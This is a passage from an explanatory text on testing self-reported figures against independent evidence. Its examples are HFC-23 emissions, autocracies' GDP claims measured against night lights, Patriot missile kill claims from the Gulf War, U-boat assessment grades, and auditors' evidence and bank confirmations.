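The researchers used a model to calculate emissions from the concentration. It divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and calculates how the gas moves between them and how fast it breaks down. A rough version can be worked out by hand. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the year's rise amounts to 13,600 tonnes. About one part in 228 of the gas in the atmosphere also breaks down each year, or 1,700 tonnes, and factories must have replaced that too, which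 brings the total to 15,300 tonnes. The full model gives 15,900 ± 900 tonnes, the highest annual figure on record.

To calculate expected emissions from developing countries, Stanley and colleagues multiplied reported HCFC-22 production by the amount of HFC-23 usually created per tonne, then subtracted what the countries said they had destroyed. China reported cutting its emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India ordered its producers to destroy HFC-23 from 13 October 2016. For developed countries, they used the emissions that governments report to the United Nations. The table gives the results in thousands of tonnes a year.

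| | Expected from reports | Inferred from the air | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, before the reported cuts | 20.8 | 14.5 | −6.3 |
| 2017 | 2.4 | 14.9 | +12.5 |

For 2017, the paper gives the gap an uncertainty of 0.7, so it is about 18 standard deviations.

That overstates the certainty, because the 2014 row shows that the expected figure can be wrong by far more than 0.7. In that year the air held less new HFC-23 than the paperwork implied. Stanley and colleagues suggest that some factories were still running equipment from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that had given them credits for destroying the gas, without reporting it. But an error as large as the 6.3 in 2014 would explain only half of the 2017 gap, and the 2014 error was in the opposite direction. The two methods had also agreed closely before 2006 and from 2009 to 2012, so the method seems sound.

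The change over time supports the same conclusion and depends less on the paperwork. Between 2014 and 2016, emissions inferred from the air fell by about 1,600 tonnes, or 11%, while China's reports implied a fall of about 13,000 tonnes. An earlier study had correctly found that the timing of the decline was consistent with China's cuts, but the decline was far too small to match the reports. HCFC-22 production fell by 6.3% over the same two years, which could account for much of the decline in emissions, and emissions rose again when production recovered in 2017.

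The total also limits how much China can have done. China's reports imply that it prevented 15,200 tonnes of emissions in 2017, and India's imply that it prevented 1,900. Atmospheric measurements suggest that all developing countries together prevented only about 4,700. Even if China prevented all of that, it fell about 10,500 tonnes short of what its reports imply. India's figure is below 4,700, so the total can't show whether India prevented all, some or none of what it reported.

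This reasoning assumes that the production figures are right. The 10,500 tonnes could instead have come from factories that reported no production. The paper says this would take hidden production of around 4,250% of the reported world total, which would be absurd, but its own figures do not support that number. Before treatment, China's factories created about 24 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of HCFC-22. At that rate, 10,500 tonnes of HFC-23 would take about 440,000 tonnes of hidden HCFC-22 production, a little under half of the reported world total of 947,000 tonnes. The 4,250% is probably a misprint for 42.5%. Hiding that much production would still be difficult, and failed cuts in China remain the likelier explanation, but the alternative deserves more weight than the printed figure suggests.

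None of this shows that China broke the Kigali Amendment, the treaty change that controls the gas. According to EFCTC's *Trends in HFC-23 By-Product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*, a paper on a fluorocarbon industry website, the amendment's duty to destroy HFC-23 began only on 1 January 2020. Whoever was responsible, the missing cuts came to 24,400 tonnes over three years, equivalent to about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly what Spain emits in a year.

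### Night lights and reported growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a total that governments report about their own economies. Nobody can measure it from outside, but satellites can detect the lights of towns, roads and factories at night. Those lights usually increase as an economy grows. In his 2022 study *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the economist Luis Martínez used them to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. Any government may want to exaggerate, but an autocracy has fewer institutions that could stop it, and its statisticians may also fear punishment. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census over the results.

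Light and GDP have different units, so Martínez could not subtract one from the other as with the salt. Instead, he estimated the elasticity of GDP to light, which is the percentage rise in reported GDP that accompanies a 1% rise in light, and checked whether it differed between democracies and autocracies. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The GDP figures came from the World Bank and the ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, which scores countries every year.

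Suppose that in democracies 10% more light usually accompanies 3% more GDP. If an autocracy's light also grows by 10% but its government reports 4% more GDP, it reports a third more growth than a democracy would. Martínez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7%. A government that did this every year from 1992 to 2013 would report total growth of 75% when the economy had really grown by 52%. The estimate measures autocracies against democracies, so if democracies exaggerate too, autocracies overstate growth by more than 35%.

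One objection is that the relationship between light and GDP may differ across economies. A good harvest, for example, raises GDP without adding the light at night that a new shopping street would. If autocracies grow more through activities that give off little light, they will honestly report more GDP for the same increase in light.

Errors in the light data could have the same effect. Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022), in *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, an International Monetary Fund paper, allow for errors in night-light data that are larger in some countries than in others. The difference matters because random error in the light makes its relationship with GDP look weaker:

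estimated elasticity = true elasticity × (real variation in light / total variation in light)

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.4 everywhere and every government reports honestly. If a quarter of the variation in democracies' light data is error and the autocracies' data have none, the estimates will be 0.3 for democracies and 0.4 for autocracies, so the autocracies will appear to overstate their growth by a third.

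Martínez replies that the difference remains after he accounts for many characteristics of the countries. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (April 2018), lists economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification among them. But he can account only for characteristics that somebody has measured. A better reply is that the difference grows when governments have more to gain from exaggerating. The earlier version reports a larger difference in years of low growth, after a country became ineligible for foreign aid, and before elections, when there is no reason to expect a satellite's errors to change.

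Luis Martinez also looked at the parts of GDP separately. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade, which trading partners also record. The exaggeration is in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify.

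That is what one would expect from governments that exaggerate where they can't be caught, but it is not conclusive. Government consumption includes spending such as soldiers' pay, which adds to GDP but produces little light, and a government might really spend more before an election. It is harder to explain all the patterns at once without exaggeration. Autocracies probably did overstate their growth on average, though the figure of 35% is less certain. That figure is also an average, like Butt's overall rate for the bomber crews, and would be about the same if half of the autocracies were honest and the other half overstated by 70%.

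### A total does not identify the false report

People who draw conclusions about individuals from group figures risk the ecological fallacy. For example, a country might have 100 state-owned factories and 100 private ones, with a sensor in each of its two regions that shows how many factories there are venting a banned gas but not which ones.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| State factories | 80 | 20 |
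| Private factories | 20 | 80 |
| Factories venting gas (known) | 20 | 10 |
| Possibility A: state / private factories venting | 20 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Possibility B: state / private factories venting | 0 / 20 | 0 / 10 |

We cannot tell from the regional totals whether the offenders are state-owned or private. The North has more state factories and more venting, which is consistent with possibility A, where every offender is state-owned. But possibility B, where every offender is private, gives exactly the same totals for both regions, and so do many mixtures of the two. Measuring the totals more precisely, or again next year, would not help.

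Totals settle the matter when they are extreme enough. If 30 factories in the North were venting, at least 10 would have to be state-owned, because the region has only 20 private ones. China reported a larger cut than all developing countries achieved together, so the same reasoning counts against its report.

Otherwise, the evaluator needs data on smaller groups. Measurements from stations or aircraft near a country can be used to divide the world total into regional totals. Stanley and colleagues cite measurements from an aircraft over India in the summer of 2016, which suggested that its factories were venting much of their HFC-23. India did not order them to stop until that October, so the measurements were not evidence of a false report, but a similar flight a year later could have tested whether the factories were obeying. Production figures for each country would also help, but governments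 treat them as confidential, and the researchers could publish only separate totals for developed and developing countries.

In the imaginary country the regional totals are already known, so only records from individual factories can help. An inspector could start with the 20 private factories in the North, because all of them are venting in possibility B and none are venting in A. Such records once existed for HFC-23. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, 19 factories published 474 monitoring reports, with measurements of the gas entering and leaving the equipment that destroyed it. The factories had a reason to exaggerate, since they earned credits for every tonne they destroyed. But air measurements supported the sum of their reports by showing that worldwide emissions fell to a low in 2009, as the reports implied. After the scheme ended, the stations went on measuring the total, but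 there were no longer factory reports to compare with it.

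## Grades of evidence and the burden of proof

Alden was left with about 150 torpedo attacks that looked like hits but that no Japanese source confirmed. The same evidence gives three different success rates, depending on whether an analyst counts these attacks as hits, counts them as misses or leaves them out. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which answer stands when evidence is missing, so it settles this choice. After the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army and its critics reached very different success rates for the Patriot missile, largely because they applied different rules to the same sparse records.

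### From 41 out of 42 to four out of 44

Iraq fired more than 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Army tried to stop them with the Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile that engineers had adapted to explode close to an incoming missile and spray it with metal pellets. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, estimates that Patriots were fired at 44 Scuds, about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. Few batteries had data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. An operator could save radar data only by pressing a button for a printout while under attack.

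TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalls that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put the Patriot missile's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The Army's figure was 96% in March 1991 and 69% in May. By December the Army claimed over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel, and in April 1992 it lowered these to 70% and 40%. With 28 engagements in Saudi Arabia and 16 in Israel, the December rates come to about 30 successes out of 44, or 69%, and the April rates to 26, or 59%.

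The early figures used a very weak definition of success. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army counted an "intercept" when a Patriot came within lethal range of a Scud and exploded, whether or not the Scud's warhead survived. The equipment could not establish even that. A Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it, but its fuse could go off at six times that distance and the computer would still record a probable kill. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) adds that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched were aimed at debris or false targets.

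The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, looked for proof that Patriots had destroyed warheads. Its September 1992 report, *Operation Desert Storm*, found strong evidence in four of the 44 engagements (about 9%), such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply amid debris. Another seven (16%) had weaker support, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close, together with a report of no damage on the ground.

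| What counts as a success | Engagements out of 44 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A destroyed warhead, with the strongest evidence | 4 | 9% |
| A destroyed warhead, claimed with high confidence | 11 | 25% |
| Any destroyed warhead the Army claimed | 22 | 50% |
| Those, plus Scuds diverted or made to explode weakly | 26 | 59% |

The counts are approximate because the Army kept its scores for individual Scuds secret. The Army's deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant the Army was surer of the results of those engagements than of the others, not that it was absolutely sure.

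### Counting a missing crater as a kill

The Army could seldom produce a damaged Scud warhead, so it relied on the absence of damage on the ground as evidence that Patriots had worked. In *Operation Desert Storm*, his April 1992 testimony to Congress for GAO, Davis explained that a laboratory report behind the Army's earlier figures assumed a Patriot had destroyed the Scud's warhead unless somebody found damage the warhead had caused. He called the assumption improper because some units had not looked for damage. The report covered only a third of the Saudi engagements and relied on one engineer who spent 24 days in the country. The engineer reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when workers had often filled the crater and removed the debris. One photograph said to show a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

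Normally, a claimant has to show that the claimed event happened. Under the Army's rule, a doubter had to show that it had not, by finding a crater. To see what this does to a success rate, let s be the true share of warheads destroyed and d the detection probability, here the chance that searchers find the damage from a warhead that exploded. If there are no duds:

reported success rate = s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

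The reported rate would be 70% if Patriots destroyed 70% of the warheads and searchers found every explosion, but also if Patriots destroyed nothing and searchers found only 30% of the explosions. The less the Army searched, the higher the reported rate would be, reaching 100% with no search at all.

GAO's strictest count has the opposite fault, because it credits a kill only if someone found proof. It therefore equals the true success rate multiplied by the chance that someone finds proof of a kill. A count of 9% could mean that Patriots destroyed 9% of the warheads and proof was found for every kill, or that they destroyed 90% and proof was found for only a tenth of the kills. The second case is unlikely for other reasons, but the count doesn't rule it out.

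A site with no damage can still be good evidence of a kill if people searched it properly. If searchers find 95% of explosions in a city, finding no damage is 20 times as likely when the warhead was destroyed as when it exploded. In a desert where nobody looks, finding no damage is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Hildreth (1992) accepted that the Army's assumption might be reasonable in dense urban areas, in a Congressional Research Service report titled *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. But in about a fifth of the claimed kills, the warhead could have come down on open or thinly populated land.

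The inference is weakened further by Scuds that no Patriot had engaged. Some of these also broke up in flight and landed with warheads that failed to explode or only partly burned. The House Committee on Government Operations notes that if a Patriot had been fired, the Army would have treated the same signs as crucial evidence of a kill. Some apparent kills would therefore have occurred even if Patriots had no effect.

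The people scoring the engagements also had an interest in the result. The Army's assessors came mainly from the Patriot project office and related offices. They had help from Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, which the Army paid $520,000 for analysis. The assessors had to resolve many conflicts between records, and Hildreth thought they tended to favour whichever source suggested a kill. Their original scoring system had no category for "unknown".

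Hildreth found only one claimed kill with credible data at every step, from the Scud's launch to its effect on the ground. He was judging whether the Army's data justified high confidence, and did not conclude that the other claims were false. He wrote that later evidence might still prove the Army right. His report and GAO's therefore support the statement that nobody had shown the Patriot to work as claimed. To show that it had failed, someone would need evidence that the warheads survived.

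### What the television cameras recorded

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought they had such evidence in television footage. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud flying at two kilometres a second moves about 67 metres between frames. A Patriot had to explode within roughly five to ten metres of the warhead to destroy it, so a viewer could not tell a hit from a near miss using the footage.

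Video could reveal a large miss. A Patriot's fireball stays almost still in the air while the Scud keeps moving, so Lewis and Postol used the Scud's movement between frames to measure the distance between them. *Video evidence on the effectiveness of patriot during the 1991 gulf war* (1993) describes one case in which the Scud was 6 millimetres past the centre of the fireball on the screen and took another nine frames to move 6 millimetres further. The gap was therefore about nine frames of flight. The Patriot might have exploded just after the previous frame, so the gap at the moment of explosion could have been up to one frame shorter. Eight frames of flight is more than 500 metres at two kilometres a second, and more than 250 metres at half that speed.

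They called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three frames. Of 32 attempts, 24 were clear misses, and in the other eight the fireball covered the Scud. For those eight, they followed the object that came out of the fireball and, where the film allowed, looked for a flash on the ground. They scored 29 engagements, including some filmed only in part, and one or two of the 29 may be duplicates. They found 28 failures, one Scud that may have landed outside the defended area, and no destroyed warheads.

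GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the footage was not reliable evidence of how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. Experts from universities, industry and government had told GAO that the pictures were poor and lacked depth, that test ranges used cameras running at 120 to 250 frames a second, and that a single camera could not measure a Patriot's miss distance. They also warned that television companies might have spliced different engagements together. GAO reported these opinions without doing its own technical review of the videos.

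Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington research institute, argued that television would always show a Patriot exploding behind the Scud, even after a perfect interception, because the Scud would have flown on before the next frame. He was right about the delay, but it can account for only one frame of movement. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, Postol replied that half of the misses were larger than 600 metres. The objection about depth also fails, because the lack of depth on a screen can only make two objects look closer together than they are. Splicing is a danger in news broadcasts, so Postol and Lewis used unedited tapes where they could get them.

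Two other objections were harder to answer. The bright object on the tapes might not have been the warhead, and the flash on the ground might have been burning fuel. Sullivan and colleagues replied that the objects reached the ground in about 12 seconds, as a warhead would, while an empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50. Six of the 18 flashes also came with extensive damage, which burning fuel alone would not explain. The panel could not fully explain why the Scuds glowed so brightly. It also checked the method without measuring the tapes itself, so an error in the measurements remains possible.

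Such an error would have to be very large for the Army's figure to be correct. If 26 of the 44 engagements succeeded, at most 18 failed, but the tapes show 26 to 28 failures even without the duplicates and the doubtful case. Counting only the engagements with a ground flash or extensive damage leaves 19 failures, one more than the Army's figure allows. Both sides could be right only if the Army's few diversions were among those 19 and nearly all of the other 25 engagements succeeded.

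The cameras recorded only about two thirds of the engagements. If Patriots had succeeded in every unrecorded engagement, the overall rate could have been as high as 41%. The footage is therefore strong evidence against the Army's figure of 59%, but it does not rule out that some Patriots destroyed warheads. William Cohen, a later defence secretary, said in 2001 that "The Patriot didn't work", which goes further than the evidence for Saudi Arabia allows.

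The evidence for Israel comes closer to supporting him. The Israelis searched quickly and systematically after each attack, mostly around Tel Aviv, where damage was easy to find. *Update to Lewis, Fetter, and Gronlund, "Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks"* (Lewis 1994) reports that the Israeli Air Force thought Patriots had probably destroyed no warheads there, though it had circumstantial evidence of one success. Israel's standard was also stricter than the Army's. American officials told GAO that Israel, in one assessment, treated any explosion on the ground as a failure. If a Patriot knocked a Scud off course and it exploded in a field, the Army could therefore count the intercept as a success while Israel counted it as a failure.

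### Judging the Patriot by casualties

Another approach is to ignore the engagements and ask whether the Scuds did less harm once Patriots were in place. Fetter, Lewis and Gronlund (1993), in *Why were Casualties so low?*, compared the 11 Scuds that reached Israel before the first battery was working with the 27 that came later.

| Average per Scud | Before Patriot | With Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured | 4.7 | 6.6 |
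| Apartments damaged | 254 | 334 |
| Apartments destroyed or seriously damaged | 40 | 34 |

Two of the three measures got worse, but the differences are not statistically significant. Only about ten warheads exploded in populated areas during the war, so one missile landing a street away could have changed the averages. Even if the Army's revised figures were correct, Patriots would have reduced casualties by no more than 16% to 40%. That effect is too small to detect among so few explosions, so the comparison cannot show whether Patriots stopped 40% of the Scuds or none.

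The damage is evidence against the 96% claim, which allows only two failures in 44 engagements. Lewis and Postol list seven Scuds that caused casualties or significant damage after the Patriot batteries had begun firing, four in Tel Aviv and three in Riyadh. The claim could be true only if Patriots engaged at most two of these seven.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, thought the limited damage was evidence that the Patriot worked. He told Congress that dozens of Scuds had flown at inhabited areas without causing catastrophic damage, so something must have been stopping them. His argument depends on how much damage the Scuds would have done without the Patriot. Fetter and colleagues estimated this from the German V-2 attacks on London, adjusting for population density, warhead size and the few minutes' warning that Israelis usually had. They calculated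 that ten explosions should have caused about 16 deaths and 47 serious injuries, but the actual numbers were two and 11.

Differences in buildings may explain most of the remaining gap. Many people in Tel Aviv lived in reinforced concrete blocks. In London, the area of structural damage had been only an eighth as large for such buildings as for brick terraces. Dividing the expected casualties by eight gives two deaths and about six serious injuries. This is a rough check because the London data on concrete buildings are limited, but it shows that casualties could have been this low even if the Patriot had no effect.

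### How often a "probably sunk" U-boat had sunk

In the Second World War, the Admiralty's U-boat Assessment Committee graded attacks on enemy submarines. Crews often could not tell what an attack had achieved, because a U-boat disappeared underwater whether it sank or escaped. An A meant that the U-boat had sunk, and a B that it had probably sunk. Lower letters covered damage and failure, and an I meant that the target had not been a submarine. The standard was demanding, and the Admiralty counted only 27 of 276 attacks in the first three months of 1943 as sinkings or probable sinkings.

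The Allies demanded more convincing evidence for an A or a B in the Second World War because they had learned after the First that fewer U-boats had sunk than they had presumed, according to *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-boats and the Results Revealed*, an appendix to a 1946 study of anti-submarine warfare. A crew that surfaced and surrendered was sure proof, and intelligence could sometimes identify the lost boat. Otherwise, the attackers had to stay and search for signs such as debris. The study compares the Allied grades with the enemy navies' own lists of losses.

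| Navy | Graded A | Graded B | A and B together | Losses on the enemy's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 72 | 7 | 79 | 80 |
| German | 391 | 213 | 604 | 643 |
| Japanese | 38 | 62 | 100 | 123 |

The totals are close, and where they differ, the assessors were too cautious. Part of the difference comes from mines and accidents that the Allies could not have known about.

The share of A grades falls from 91% for Italian boats to 65% for German and 38% for Japanese ones, but this doesn't mean that attacks on the Japanese worked less well. Italian crews tended to surface and surrender, while Japanese crews seldom did. Allied ships in the Pacific also had less time to stay and search, and intelligence was harder to get. The grades therefore reflected how much evidence an attack left behind as well as what it achieved. GAO's 9% figure for the Patriot has the same limitation.

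To use a grade on a new claim, an evaluator needs to know how often earlier claims with that grade proved true. Working this out is called calibration:

accuracy of a grade = claims with that grade that proved true / claims with that grade that someone later checked

If 60 out of 100 checked claims graded B ("probably sunk") proved to be sinkings, a new B claim from similar fighting has about a 60% chance of being a sinking. Without that check, "probably sunk" could mean 55% to one officer and 95% to another. The Patriot's "high confidence" label could only rank claimed kills, because nobody had a record to calibrate it against.

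The matching U-boat totals do not show what share of the attacks graded B were sinkings. If every A and every B was a sinking, they account for 604 of the 643 German losses, leaving 39 for mines, accidents and attacks with lower grades. If every A but only 60% of the Bs were sinkings, they account for 519, leaving 124 for those other causes. Both possibilities are consistent with the table. The totals are more informative for only one early period, July 1940 to March 1941, when the Allies gave 13 As and seven Bs and Germany lost 13 boats. None of those seven Bs has ever been confirmed.

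Checking the accuracy of the Bs requires matching each attack to a particular boat, which did not always succeed, according to the study. It also describes any single B as "questionable" evidence that a U-boat had sunk. After the war, American assessors lowered a B from May 1942 to an I because German records showed no U-boat in the area. They also raised two other attacks, made about eight hours apart in the same place, both to B because they could not tell which had been more effective. If only one U-boat sank there, at least one of those Bs is wrong.

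Wrecks provide another check. In 1946 the Admiralty decided which attacks had sunk which U-boats in the last year of the war. *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* (McCartney, 2020) compared those decisions with 33 wrecks and found them 57% accurate. For the First World War, *The Archaeology of First World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel* (McCartney, 2019) found 48% of 37 assessments accurate. With so few wrecks, the improvement could be due to chance. The Admiralty told Parliament in 1947 that comparing British and German records was unlikely to change its published totals much (Hansard, 1947). That may well have been right, because crediting a sinking to the wrong attack doesn't change the total.

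A calibrated grade can also mislead when conditions change, as Butt's average did when the targets changed. Attackers in the Pacific had less chance to search, so more real sinkings there were probably graded B, and a B may have been right more often than in the Atlantic.

### How much proof to ask for

Courts, historians and intelligence analysts all judge events they did not see, but they follow different rules when the evidence is insufficient.

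| Who judges | Usual standard | When the evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant goes free |
| Civil court | More likely than not | The party that had to prove the claim loses |
| Historian | The explanation that best fits the surviving evidence | The question stays open |
| Intelligence analyst | A stated probability, with a separate level of confidence | The analyst still gives an estimate, with low confidence |

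A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule for cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. A historian can wait for another archive to open. An analyst usually can't wait, because a commander will act with or without an answer. The analyst therefore reports how uncertain the answer is and leaves the commander to decide whether to rely on it.

What counts as good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that a claim is true, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of accepting a false claim, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting is the cheaper choice when:

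p > cost of accepting a false claim / (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true claim)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil court. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

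The same claim about the Patriot can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. Suppose a Scud is approaching a city, and failing to stop a warhead that a Patriot could have stopped would be 20 times as bad as wasting a Patriot. The crew should fire if the chance of success is above 1/21, or about 5%, so a 9% success rate would be enough. (A wasted Patriot can do harm beyond the price of the missile, since the Israeli Air Force counted eight that dived into the ground in Israel.) Now suppose a general is deciding whether to leave troops without shelters because Patriots will protect them. If being wrong would be 50 times as bad as building shelters that nobody needed, he should want to be 98% sure that the Patriots will work. The House committee feared this second mistake, because commanders who believed the Army's figures might rely on Patriots to stop nearly every missile.

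A strict standard suits a decision about a single claim better than an estimate of a total. An escort captain has good reason to want grade A proof before he gives up the hunt, because he will lose the U-boat if he leaves. But an analyst who counted only grade A claims would have put Germany's losses at 391 boats when the true number was 643, an underestimate of 39%. To estimate the total, she should weight every claim, including those with lower grades, by how often claims of its grade prove true, since some of the U-boats in the lower grades had also sunk.

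## How auditors obtain evidence the company does not control

The people who scored the Patriot had to use whatever evidence remained after the war. A financial auditor can usually ask for more records, but most of them come from the company whose figures she is judging.

A company's accounts are a self-report by its managers. The auditor gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, an error or falsehood large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. She splits the accounts into smaller claims, judges where a misstatement is likely, gathers evidence about each claim and decides whether she has enough. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with their own additions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)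 sets the rules for audits of listed companies.

### Splitting a figure into assertions

Suppose a drug wholesaler's accounts show €10 million of stock. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, divides the claims managers make by reporting such a figure into five assertions.

| Assertion | What it means for the stock | How the auditor might test it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The goods are there | Pick entries from the stock list and find the goods in the warehouse |
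| Completeness | The list leaves nothing out | Pick goods in the warehouse and find them on the list |
| Valuation | They are worth €10 million | Check purchase invoices and the prices customers paid after the year end |
| Rights | The company owns them | Read the purchase contracts and ask lenders about claims on the goods |
| Presentation | The accounts describe them properly | Compare the notes to the accounts with the contracts and the accounting rules |

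Evidence for one assertion may be useless for another. For example, an auditor who finds a warehouse full of expired medicine has good evidence that the stock exists, but very poor evidence that it is worth €10 million.

An auditor who starts from the company's inventory list can find entries with no goods behind them, but not goods that the list omits. Omission is the usual worry with debts, because managers who want the company to look healthy have more reason to leave a debt out than to make one up. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)*, the Irish edition of the international standard on evidence, explains that testing the recorded debts is irrelevant to finding missing ones. The auditor should instead look at payments made after the year end, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

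### Deciding where to look hardest

Auditors decide how much to test with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls, such as a second signature on payments, fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it, which equals one minus their detection probability. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen and the misstated accounts receive a clean opinion.

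Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She estimates the inherent risk of overstated stock at 80% and the control risk at 50%, so she expects a misstatement to get past the company's controls in 40% of such audits. She can then allow a detection risk of 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. For prepaid rent, with an inherent risk of 40% and a control risk of 25%, she can allow a detection risk of 50%, so she needs to do much less testing.

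The main criticism is that the model multiplies the three risks as if they were independent, when a dishonest manager raises all of them at once by inventing stock, overriding the controls and preparing the documents that the auditor will examine. Suppose 10 companies in 100 have such a manager. In those 10, a misstatement is certain, the controls always fail and the auditor's tests miss it 60% of the time. In the other 90, the three risks are 30%, 30% and 10%. The averages across all 100 companies are 37%, 37% and 15%, which multiply to about a 2% risk of an undetected misstatement. The true figure is nearly 7%, because the auditor misses the misstatement at six of the dishonest companies and about one of the others.

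An audit risk of 5% means that the auditor passes a misstatement in 5% of all audits, though people misread it as the share of clean opinions that are wrong. In 1,000 audits like that of the stock, 400 companies have a misstatement, and the auditor catches 350 and passes 50. She also passes the 600 companies whose figures are sound, so 50 of her 650 clean opinions, or 7.7%, are wrong. If all 1,000 companies had a misstatement and she caught 95% of them, audit risk would still be 5%, but all 50 of her clean opinions would be wrong.

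In practice the percentages are mostly guesses, and many auditors write "high" or "low" instead. Auditors can reasonably use the model to decide where to look hardest, but it gives poor estimates of how often they are wrong.

### Which evidence counts for more

The international standard gives five generalisations about reliability.

| Usually more reliable | Usually less reliable |
|---|---|
| Evidence from an independent source outside the company | Evidence from the company |
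| Company records under effective controls | Company records under weak controls |
| What the auditor observes or obtains directly | What she hears about or infers |
| Documents | Spoken statements |
| Original documents | Copies and scans |

The American list is the same except that it has no general rule preferring documents to oral statements. Under both standards, gathering more poor evidence does not make up for its low quality. The PCAOB adds that questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself, and that people may follow a procedure more carefully while an auditor is watching.

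IAASA calls these generalisations "subject to important exceptions". For example, evidence from an outsider may be unreliable if the outsider doesn't know the answer. The generalisations can also conflict, and the list has no rule for choosing between them. An auditor might receive a scanned letter directly from a bank and an original letter from the finance director. The scan is usually better evidence, even though it is a copy, because the finance director has had no chance to alter it.

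An auditor can work out what to expect for some figures, as Stanley and colleagues did for HFC-23. AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, requires auditors who rely on this method to check the data behind the expectation and to decide what difference they will accept without further investigation. Suppose a landlord rents out 200 flats at €1,000 a month each, so the auditor expects €2.4 million of rent a year. She will accept a difference of up to €100,000, but the accounts show €2.9 million. The managers explain that they bought 40 more flats on the first day of the year. That would account for €480,000 of the €500,000 difference, but she still needs evidence of the purchase, such as entries in the land register.

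A recent amendment to the American auditing standard AS 1105 covers documents that come from outside the company but reach the auditor through it, such as a bank statement that the finance department forwards as a file. The auditor must find out where the file came from and how the company handled it, and must either test the file for changes or test the controls that should prevent them. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), the requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

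The international rules may change as well. In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 on evidence, ISA 520 on analytical procedures, and ISA 330 on how auditors respond to risk. The drafts would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas they now only have to consider it, according to AUASB's consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). They would also drop the rule that auditors must test every material figure directly, not just the controls around it, no matter how low they think the risk is. Without that rule, a mistaken risk assessment would do more harm, although the drafts add a final check on whether the evidence is sufficient. IAASB aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). They would apply to accounting periods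 starting about 18 months after approval, around the middle of 2029.

### Writing directly to the bank

An auditor who cannot see inside a company's bank account can ask the bank for a confirmation. A confirmation is a written reply that an outsider sends directly to the auditor. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires the auditor herself to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies. For cash that a third party holds, she must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at the holder's records, for example on the bank's secure website.

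Most of the detailed rules exist to stop a company from writing its own confirmation. If the bank replies to the company, the auditor must ask the bank to reply again, directly to her. A spoken answer does not count. An unexpected return address or a missing signature is a sign that someone may have intercepted the reply. She may use a firm that relays requests and replies electronically, but not if the company could override that firm's controls. FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), a draft from Britain's audit regulator, would also require auditors to test the addresses before sending anything, because a company could supply an accomplice's address.

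A genuine bank clerk may also sign without checking the amount. The auditor can reduce that risk by leaving the amount blank for the clerk to fill in, but fewer people reply to these requests because they take more work.

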